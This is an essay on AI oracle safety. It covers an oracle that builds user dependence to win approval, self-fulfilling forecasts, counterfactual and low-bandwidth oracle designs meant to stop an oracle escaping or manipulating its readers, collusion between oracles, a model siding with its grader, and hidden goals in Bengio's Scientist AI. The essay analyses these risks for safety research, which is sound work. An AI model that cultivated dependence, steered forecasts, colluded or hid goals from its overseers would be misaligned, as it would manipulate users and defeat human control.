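Oberman assumes that the oracle's reward is the user's approval. In each round, the oracle can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. The second option gets less approval in that round but raises approval in every later round, because users who already rely on the oracle question its answers less and rate them higher.

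Whether it pays depends on the discount factor, which sets how much the oracle values later approval. At a factor of 0.95, approval in the next round is worth 95% as much as approval now, and approval in the round after that is worth about 90%. The oracle gains by building dependence only if its discount factor is above a threshold:

patience threshold = cost ÷ (approval gain × cultivation + cost × (1 − decay))

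The approval loss is how much approval the oracle loses by sending the less useful answer. The approval gain is how much more approval per round the oracle would get from a user who relied on it completely than from one who didn't rely on it at all.

In Oberman's example, the approval gain is 1, each dependence-building message loses 0.1 of approval, cultivation is 0.01 and there is no decay. The first such message raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Without discounting, the oracle would need ten later rounds to make up the loss. The threshold discount factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.909, because it makes all later rounds together worth exactly ten present ones.

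At a discount factor of 0.95, an endless series of later rounds is worth 19 present ones, so the first message loses 0.1 and gains 0.19. The gain is smaller if reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. In a 15-round session, 14 rounds follow the first message and the gain is 0.097, so the best policy is never to build dependence. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which exceeds the loss, so the best policy is to build some.

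The switch is sudden, but its effect is tiny at first. Applying Oberman's formulas to longer sessions at the same discount factor gives these results:

| Rounds in a session | Rounds spent building dependence | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The oracle builds dependence early, when it has the most time to benefit, and stops when the remaining gains no longer outweigh the loss from building more. With no limit on the session and a discount factor of 0.99, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%.

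These figures depend heavily on the numbers Oberman chose. If reliance decayed by 5% a round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and an oracle with a discount factor of 0.95 would not build dependence however long the relationship lasted. The more robust conclusion is that the same reward can produce a harmless oracle in short relationships and a dependence-building one in long ones. Developers who test an oracle only in short sessions could therefore miss the problem.

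### What each safeguard limits

Oberman measures a person's control by what they can still guarantee, whatever the oracle says. In the example, the user chooses each round between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but the oracle recommends the easy one. At 47% reliance, the user can count on doing the hard task only 53% of the time.

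An oracle that always recommended the hard task would not harm this user, but the guarantee would be just as low, because the user could not resist if the advice changed. Oberman takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

As a safeguard, developers might check before release that users mostly ignore the oracle and that no single message could change their behaviour much. In Oberman's version of this check, a message passes if it changes the user's behaviour by no more than their current level of reliance. Every message passes, because someone who follows advice 10% of the time can't be swayed more than 10% of the time, yet reliance can keep rising. Oberman proves that no limit based only on the starting level of reliance can rule out an almost total loss of control, since a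 patient enough oracle can bring it about from any starting level.

That proof applies to checks that ignore how far ahead the oracle looks. A developer who knew the discount factor and the other numbers in the example could have predicted the 47%. But cultivation and decay are hard to measure before anyone has used the oracle for long.

A cap would keep reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. For instance, a driver could use the assistant for no more than one trip in ten. In the two-task example, a 10% cap means the user loses at most 10% of the value.

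The general guarantee is much weaker, because one bad choice can leave a person worse off in every later round. If each round is worth at most 1, Oberman's limit on the loss is the cap divided by (1 − discount factor)². At a discount factor of 0.95, all the rounds together are worth at most 20. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4, but a 5% cap limits it only to 20, the most a person could lose anyway. Unless the cap is very low, the oracle also still has a reason to build dependence up to the cap.

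The third safeguard is a reset, which returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If the sessions between resets are short enough, the oracle has no incentive to build dependence because it has no time to benefit from it. However, a reset doesn't limit the oracle's influence within a session, which could be large if the user trusts the oracle from the start.

The reset, which Oberman calls a "memory wipe", clears the oracle's memory but doesn't change the driver's habits. If the driver still follows the oracle's route the next morning without checking it, the oracle still benefits from the previous day's advice. The reset would remove the incentive only if the driver's reliance also faded between sessions, or if training rewarded the oracle for each session separately.

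None of these safeguards undoes steering that has already happened. Suppose an oracle keeps suggesting that a couple sell their house, and a cap holds their chance of following each suggestion to 1%. The chance that they have sold it is 63% after 100 suggestions and over 99% after 500, and resetting their reliance after the sale won't reverse it.

Oberman also shows that a cap does limit the loss as calculated on the first day. If the couple discount each round at 0.95, their expected loss is about 16% of the value of keeping the house, because most of the risk is far in the future and so is heavily discounted. Both calculations are correct, but the earlier one is closer to what the couple would care about after losing the house.

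### Does reliance depend on how good the advice is?

Under Oberman's rule, a message's effect on reliance doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. He assumes this so that his guarantees hold in the worst case, but a real driver would probably stop trusting an assistant that kept sending them down dead ends. He also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who is told to make an odd turn, infers that there is traffic ahead, and takes a third road instead of the usual or suggested one.

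In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how good an AI's advice is. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how the AI's record affected how persuasive it was.

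When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an AI with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that was not reliable. Oberman's assumption therefore seems reasonable when people don't find out whether the advice was right, which may be the case for someone who asks whether to forgive a sister but not for a driver, who finds out within the hour.

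The experiments give less support to the idea that reliance grows. Participants tended to rely heavily on the AI from the first conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw the AI had been wrong. But five conversations can't show what happens over a year, and many participants had probably used such models before, so their reliance may have grown before the experiment.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This fits Oberman's view that the manner of a message matters as well as its content, but the finding concerns persuasion in one conversation, not lasting dependence.

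### Do users approve of handing over their judgement?

Oberman's argument also requires that users reward an oracle for their own dependence on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. In it, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

The researchers call a person disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers had an AI classifier rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user. For example, some users asked for word-for-word messages to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later said they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

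Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

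Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had apparently acted against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

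These ratings support Oberman's assumption that approval can reward dependence, but they cast doubt on his assumption that building dependence lowers approval at first. If users like such answers immediately, the oracle loses no approval by building dependence, and the patience threshold is zero or less. Even an oracle that cared only about approval for its current answer would then have no reason to avoid building dependence, and ending the session after 15 rounds wouldn't help.

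The ratings can't show whether reliance grows with use, because each one covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. A conversation can also distort someone's judgement without making them rely on the model more next time.

A further test suggests that training may create less of this incentive than raw ratings would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and scored them with a preference model of the kind used in training. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often they were disempowering, so the preference model neither favoured such replies much nor discouraged them.

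In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the subjects where it was already most frequent. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the model, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so the trend doesn't show that any individual became more reliant.

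Oberman's third major assumption is that the user's goals stay the same. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study repeatedly asked Claude to decide whether a partner was "toxic" and whether they themselves had behaved well. Someone who does this long enough may come to want whatever the model says they should want, and would then have lost nothing by their new standards. Oberman leaves such changes to future work. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user adopting values that were not their own, but they could have detected one only if the user had recognised the harm in the same conversation.

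### Asking AI what to do about personal questions

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to find out whether individuals become more reliant. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) did this for personal questions with no agreed right answer. In the paper, people use a model as an oracle when they treat it as an authority on such questions, for example by asking "What should I do this evening?" instead of asking for options.

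The researchers analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages that used the model as an oracle rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 between time and the share in each three-month period. People asked the model more often to make a decision or interpret a situation, and less often to set out possible approaches.

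Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the kind of request they made most often to AI. Participants ranked asking the model to decide for them fourth, but it was the most common request in their records. After seeing their results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

This is the most direct evidence that reliance grows, but the way Cheng and colleagues recruited people may have exaggerated the growth. They accepted only people who regularly used AI for personal matters and had already had more than 50 conversations. Someone who had tried asking a chatbot about their marriage and given up would probably not have qualified, and the histories of today's heavy users will tend to show growth. The models also improved over those years, so asking them for more may have been sensible.

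An average can also rise without anyone changing their habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users changed very little. The population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently. The study measured features such as the kind of task and the complexity of messages, not whether people deferred to the model, so its results don't contradict those from the 52 donors. But they show why a rising average is weak evidence that individuals are becoming dependent.

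Experiments provide better evidence of what causes people to use AI this way. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with an AI, which some of them believed was another person. Participants asked for a judgement or decision in 20% of their messages when they thought they were talking to an AI and in 11% when they thought it was a person. Some of the gap may come from the replies, since the AI wrote differently when it was pretending to be human.

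The researchers also analysed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked regularly to an AI that affirmed their views, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. The share of messages that used the AI as an oracle was 5.4% with the affirming version, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the balanced one. That share rose significantly over the three weeks only with the affirming version.

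A model's behaviour can therefore affect how people consult it, as Oberman assumes, but the difference here was only about one message in a hundred. An AI that disagreed with people had about the same overall effect, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Both versions took a side, which may have encouraged users to ask for verdicts.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked participants in the same trial how inclined they were to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. The shift appeared early and persisted, and it seemed to come more from feeling understood than from feeling certain.

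Under Oberman's rule, reliance can rise quickly and then plateau if cultivation and decay are both high. Reliance should then also fall quickly once the person stops using the AI. If it didn't, the rule would need changing, because with low decay reliance should have kept rising for longer.

### Relying on an adviser and losing a skill

After a year, Oberman's driver relies on the route without checking it and has lost the skill to work it out alone. Oberman's equation tracks only the reliance. Reliance and loss of skill don't always go together. A taxi driver may follow an app on every trip and still know the city well, and someone who deletes the app may have forgotten the way.

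A reset could end someone's reliance immediately, but it wouldn't bring back a lost skill. Oberman acknowledges this and adds that skills can fade through disuse even if the oracle has no incentive to weaken them. A cap has the same weakness. It protects the choices people make for themselves, but those choices are worth less if people have become worse at making them.

Losing a skill can also make further reliance sensible. Suppose a driver finds a good route on 90% of trips and an app does so on 85%, so she does better by ignoring the app. If following it for a year reduces her own rate to 60%, she would then do better by continuing to follow it, even though the app has not improved. Advising her to trust her own judgement at that point would make her journeys worse.

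Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Losing a skill is more serious if it makes a person less able to tell when the adviser is wrong.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that even a short period of AI help can leave people doing worse on fraction problems when they work alone. In the better controlled of its two experiments, 585 people first solved three easy problems unaided. They then did 11 more, either alone or with GPT-5 available to give them the answers. Finally, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

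The first experiment had shown a much larger gap, 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and weak solvers could pass that test only with AI help. The smaller gap is therefore the better estimate.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost as many as people who worked alone. Those who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% for people who worked alone. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between them could explain these gaps.

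The experiment doesn't show that participants lost skill at fractions. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while many in the other group had practised on hardly any. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect may not apply to every kind of task, and they don't know whether it builds up over months.

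Studies that measure only reliance would miss such a loss. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that long-term research has mostly examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. Someone who follows a model that is nearly always right will appear to rely on it appropriately, even if they are losing the ability to spot its rare mistakes. Researchers could detect this by taking the model away from regular users after several months and comparing their judgement with that of similar people who had never used it.

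## Can an AI be built with no stake in what its answers cause?

The oracle in Oberman's model made users dependent on it because its reward depended on how they behaved later. Caps on use and memory resets limit what it can gain from their dependence. Developers could instead try to remove that gain by training an AI whose reward doesn't depend on what people do with its answers.

Designers might start by rewarding an AI for accuracy instead of approval. A forecaster rewarded only for being right seems to have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. This is true of weather forecasts, because they don't affect the weather, but it stops being true when the people a forecast is about can hear it and respond.

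### How a reward for accuracy can reward steering

Suppose an oracle that depositors trust publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 20%, a few customers withdraw their money, and the chance of failure becomes 20%. If it announces 95%, most customers do, and the chance becomes 95%. Both predictions are calibrated, and both are self-fulfilling, since each is correct only because the oracle announced it.

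The two forecasts don't score equally well, though. Suppose developers use the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better.

| Announced chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475 |

An oracle scored on accuracy therefore does better by announcing the failure. This incentive requires no hostility toward the bank and no plan beyond this one forecast. Near-certain events are easier to forecast, so the oracle gains by making events more certain in either direction. If announcing a 1% chance of failure would reduce the actual chance to 1%, the oracle would score better still, at about 0.01.

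The same reward can even favour a dishonest forecast. Suppose a second bank has a 10% chance of failing if the oracle announces 0%, and each extra percentage point announced adds half a point to the risk. Only an announcement of 20% would match the risk it produces, and its expected error is 0.16. The oracle scores best by announcing 0%, which has an expected error of only 0.10 because it keeps the actual risk down to 10%.

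*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards honest probabilities most as long as the forecast can't affect the event. When the forecast can affect it, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, other scoring rules can bring the best report arbitrarily close to an honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is impossible for predictions with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan added audits to the model and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages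 such manipulation.

Even an honest oracle would have to choose between two honest forecasts for the first bank. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, an online forum about AI safety, point out that people would like it to choose whichever is better for humanity. But an AI that could be trusted to do that would need good values, and oracles were supposed to avoid the need to give an AI good values.

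Another option is for the oracle to report a set of self-consistent values instead of choosing one, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes. The set shrinks to a single number when the announcement makes no difference. For the bank, an even-handed answer would have to cover both 20% and 95%. Depositors would learn little from that, but it would alert a regulator that the announcement itself could decide the outcome.

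Rubi and Johannes worry about much larger effects. They note that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. An oracle would need enormous influence to bring about such a world, while the bank's failure requires only a trusted forecaster and some nervous depositors.

The incentive also depends on how developers train the oracle. A model that learns only from historical records can't improve its score by steering events, because its forecasts come too late to affect them. But those records contain no examples of the model's own forecasts changing anything. Rubi and Johannes say it is therefore unclear what the model will do once people read its answers. It might forecast the world as its answer will change it, or the world as it would have been without the answer.

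### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two ways to keep an oracle useful without giving it a reason to manipulate its readers. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and knows at least one message that would lead people to release it.

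The first design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. On most occasions, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
3. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits to see what happens, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

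The oracle's reward equals its accuracy score if the answer stays hidden and zero if people read it. The oracle would therefore earn nothing by persuading readers to release it.

Suppose the first bank has an 8% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. When the oracle's answer is hidden, answering 8% gives an expected squared error of about 0.07, while answering 95% gives 0.83. The oracle can't make a 95% forecast come true, since no depositor will see it, so its best answer is 8%. It gives the same answer when people will read it, because it has to answer before it can tell whether the answer will be hidden.

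*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to check a design like this by drawing it. The diagram has one node for the AI's decision, one for its reward and others for relevant parts of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. The AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. It can act on that incentive only if a chain of arrows also leads from its decision to that thing.

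When an ordinary oracle is scored on accuracy, its answer affects the state of the world, which in turn affects its reward. For a counterfactual oracle, one of these two causal links is always missing.

| | Can the answer change the world? | Can the world change the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |

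The counterfactual oracle thus has either the ability to steer the world or an incentive to do so, but never both. However, a diagram can leave out connections its designer doesn't know about. Everitt and colleagues mention that someone made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which its makers presumably hadn't foreseen. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle can't write an answer that corrupts the automated scorer. If it could, it could reward itself without being accurate.

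### What the counterfactual oracle can and can't answer

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length and answer several questions at once, but an automated system must be able to score each answer later. A share price in three months is therefore a suitable subject. "Will this treatment work?" is suitable only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.

The oracle also predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company made a fixed profit if its forecast stayed hidden, but 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if the forecast became public. So a company that would have made 6 with its forecast hidden made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

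With training, the error in the hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the public forecasts stayed wrong. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been right for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But an oracle rewarded for finding that number would have been setting the company's profit as much as predicting it.

Whether this error matters depends on the decision. A regulator considering a quiet rescue of the bank wants to know what will happen if nobody says anything, and 8% is the right answer to that. A newspaper deciding whether to publish the forecast needs to know what effect publication would have, which this oracle has no incentive to predict.

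Training is also slow because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide only 100 training examples. Rubi and Johannes add that people whose answer stays hidden will be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. If they read the second answer, the oracle will have influenced the events that determine the reward for the hidden one.

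The design can fail in a similar way when there is more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but knows that people will see the other's. In the bank example, if one oracle publishes 95%, depositors will panic even if the other's forecast stays hidden, so the other's most accurate answer is also 95%, and vice versa. Two oracles could therefore bring down a bank although neither had anything to gain from its answer being read. Several companies already offer AI models that answer the same questions, so this is a more practical objection than a corrupted scorer.

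### Choosing from a short list of answers

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers its designers think are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If none of the permitted answers would persuade anyone to release the oracle, it can't escape by answering, however much it would gain.

For example, the list might name five companies, and the question might be which one's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this reward:

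reward = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) ÷ (number of companies − 1)

The oracle gets a reward of 1 if its choice does best, 0.75 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. The designers must settle each reward before asking the next question, so that the oracle gains nothing by using one answer to prepare for another.

This oracle can still steer events by choosing among the permitted answers. If investors follow its tip, their buying alone may raise the price of the shares it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had not answered. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely. "Will the bank fail?" is one of these, even if the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no".

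Useful warnings cause the opposite problem. Suppose a council asks which of five bridges will crack this winter, and repairs whichever one the oracle names. That bridge won't crack, so even the best answer will look wrong and earn no reward. A counterfactual oracle could handle this question because its reward depends only on winters when nobody read the warning, but the council would have to let the bridge crack in those winters.

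The low-bandwidth oracle is better than the counterfactual oracle at questions that call for human judgement. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund. The funder could fund both the oracle's suggestion and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion turned out, even if that judgement was entirely subjective. This would be hard with a counterfactual oracle, since nobody could act on a suggestion they hadn't read.

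One objection is that a series of short answers can convey as much as a long one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one message from more than a million. Someone who wanted a harmful computer program could ask whether its first binary digit is a 1, then ask the same about each digit that follows until they had the whole program.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a version of this in which the danger comes from the oracles. Suppose designers think messages of up to five binary digits are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten digits. They could ask two oracles for five digits each. This causes no problem if the designers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a message that gets both released.

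Settling each reward separately protects against oracles that would collude. It does much less to stop a malicious user, who wants the whole program and will put it together. Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can express, but a single short answer can still do great harm if the question is important enough. A president who asks whether a foreign government is bluffing may go to war because the oracle answers "yes".

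### How Scientist AI would work

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an AI that would escape if it could, and try to ensure it would gain nothing by escaping. Yoshua Bengio and others hope to train an AI that never develops a preference for escaping. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Scientist AI that would explain the world instead of acting on it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed a more formal safety argument for the Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

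They blame the usual training methods for giving AI models goals nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training on human approval then rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. Scientist AI would avoid both methods.

The first step is to record most text as something somebody said. Where a conventional model might learn from the bare sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", the Predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts. The Predictor would also have to estimate whether each recorded claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

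Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of being insolvent, and then an online post states that it is. Such a post has a 60% chance of appearing if the bank is insolvent and a 10% chance if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the post raises the chance of insolvency to 24%. An AI that imitated the post would repeat that the bank was insolvent, but one that explained the post would put the chance of insolvency at 24%.

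The Predictor would start with a prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours simpler theories, and update it on all the evidence it has. The result is called the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a subject as large as the world, so a neural network would approximate it. For hard questions, a second component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is to be true.

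The third element is consequence-invariant training, in which developers never select or reward the model for what its deployed answers cause. They train it on a fixed dataset and score it only on how far its answers are from the posterior. They must not compare saved versions of the model by how accurate each was after release, because this would favour versions that had made the world easier to predict. They can use what happens after release only as ordinary data for a later model.

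The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, it could report that announcing 95% would probably ruin the bank, but its training would never have rewarded it for ruining or saving a bank.

Bengio and colleagues define this neutrality mathematically. If the prior treats two futures as equally likely given the same past, the training process must work in exactly the same way when they are swapped. In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts can shift the odds. A predictor that satisfied the definition couldn't push the point towards +10 from every position, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10 from the mirror-image positions. It could still push the point towards zero from both sides, because swapping left and right leaves that behaviour unchanged. The definition therefore rules out many kinds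 of steering but not all, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how much protection it would give in a realistic case.

The last element is a guardrail that can withhold an answer. People specify a harm to avoid, and the Predictor estimates how likely that harm is if the system releases the answer and if it gives none. If releasing the answer would raise that likelihood too much, the system reports "no prediction".

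Suppose the specified harm is the bank's failure, which has an 8% chance if the oracle makes no forecast. Announcing a 20% chance would multiply the odds of failure by about 3, and announcing a 95% chance would multiply them by about 218. A guardrail that allowed at most a tenfold increase in the odds would block the second forecast. When several forecasts would each make themselves true, Bengio and colleagues propose that the surrounding software choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the less harmful one. Somebody would still have to decide that the bank should survive and write that into the criteria.

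The guardrail can fail because withholding an answer can also influence people. If depositors learn that the system withholds forecasts that might ruin a bank, "no prediction" could itself start a panic. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from game theory. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker can't tell which. Without an AI, the attacker chooses a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2.

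Now suppose an AI on the defender's side knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, and that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

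### What does the safety proof establish?

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The theorem states that the chance of getting one is at most the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error
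- the most by which training can multiply that share.

If at most one in a trillion random Predictors were dangerous, and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. The one in a trillion and the 1,000 are invented. Bengio and colleagues say that in practice nobody can compute either number directly, and that tests could show a proposed value is too low but couldn't prove it right.

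The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The guardrail would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000.

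They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the result is very different. Suppose 1% of Predictors share a blind spot, such as failing to recognise that constant flattery can feed a delusion. Each might then approve all 10,000 replies because of that one error. The share of dangerous Predictors would be 1%, and the theorem would guarantee very little.

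For the second number, Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not select for dangerous Predictors, because it never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever made a Predictor dangerous also made it easier for training to find or better at explaining the data. The theorem assumes that any such effect is limited.

The wider argument also depends on the following assumptions:

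- Nobody has designed the prior or chosen the data to steer the results.
- The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior perfectly. This must hold for the whole series of answers, since many acceptable releases could add up to a harmful one.
- People have specified the right harm. Bengio and colleagues call this very difficult and don't try to solve it.

If the guardrail is adequate in this sense, a simpler result holds even if the two numbers are not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This result doesn't establish how safe the Predictor is before then, which is the question the main theorem was meant to answer.

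Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers from the argument: honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people misusing an honest Predictor, attempts to trick the system, agents that developers build on top of it, and interactions between several Predictors. When several counterfactual oracles interact, they can accidentally produce self-fulfilling predictions.

The design also remains largely untested. The paper sets requirements for the software that turns raw text into recorded claims, but doesn't provide a finished method. The design also requires a Predictor trained from scratch, so developers couldn't simply convert an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with converted models could still provide evidence for the approach.

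### Could it still have hidden goals?

A common objection is that a system can develop goals that its training never rewarded. A network that gets very good at prediction might contain a planning process that comes to pursue its own aim. Yudkowsky feared that prediction itself could also become the aim.

The 2025 proposal responds that hidden goals would be a disadvantage. A theory of the world that included a secret agenda would need a longer description, and the prior halves a theory's probability for each extra binary digit. Ten extra digits would make it 1,024 times less likely. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for its predictions. Under the proposal, the AI would start afresh with each question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

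The 2026 paper adds that the theorem applies regardless of where a hidden goal comes from. The Predictor could do serious harm only by repeatedly underestimating danger in a coordinated way, and Predictors that do this should be rare.

These replies are most convincing about goals that training would otherwise have taught. OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with its grader during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. Consequence-invariant training would forbid such rewards for the effects of deployed answers. The replies are weaker against a goal that arises by accident, because a goal with a short description can produce a lot of coordinated behaviour. For example, a Predictor that followed the one-sentence rule "Underestimate any danger that would get this answer withheld" would make thousands of matching errors. Whether training could accidentally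 produce such a goal is an empirical question, and nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI to test.

A related objection is that a model may have latent knowledge, meaning information it has learned that doesn't appear in its answers. A Predictor might represent internally that a chemical is poisonous and still answer that it is probably safe. Answers that look honest would then be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

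Bengio and colleagues reply that their design would make much of this knowledge visible. Users could ask whether a claim is true, separately from asking what people say about it. For hard questions, the Explainer would have to spell out its intermediate steps, which would help determine the final probability. An explanation that looked plausible but didn't support its conclusion would contain inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

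They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network knows may be impossible to put into words. They again fall back on the theorem, which implies that a Predictor that used hidden knowledge to cause harm would have to either reveal its plan in an explanation or make the pattern of errors that they expect to be rare. The answer to this objection therefore depends on the same two unmeasured numbers as the answer about hidden goals.

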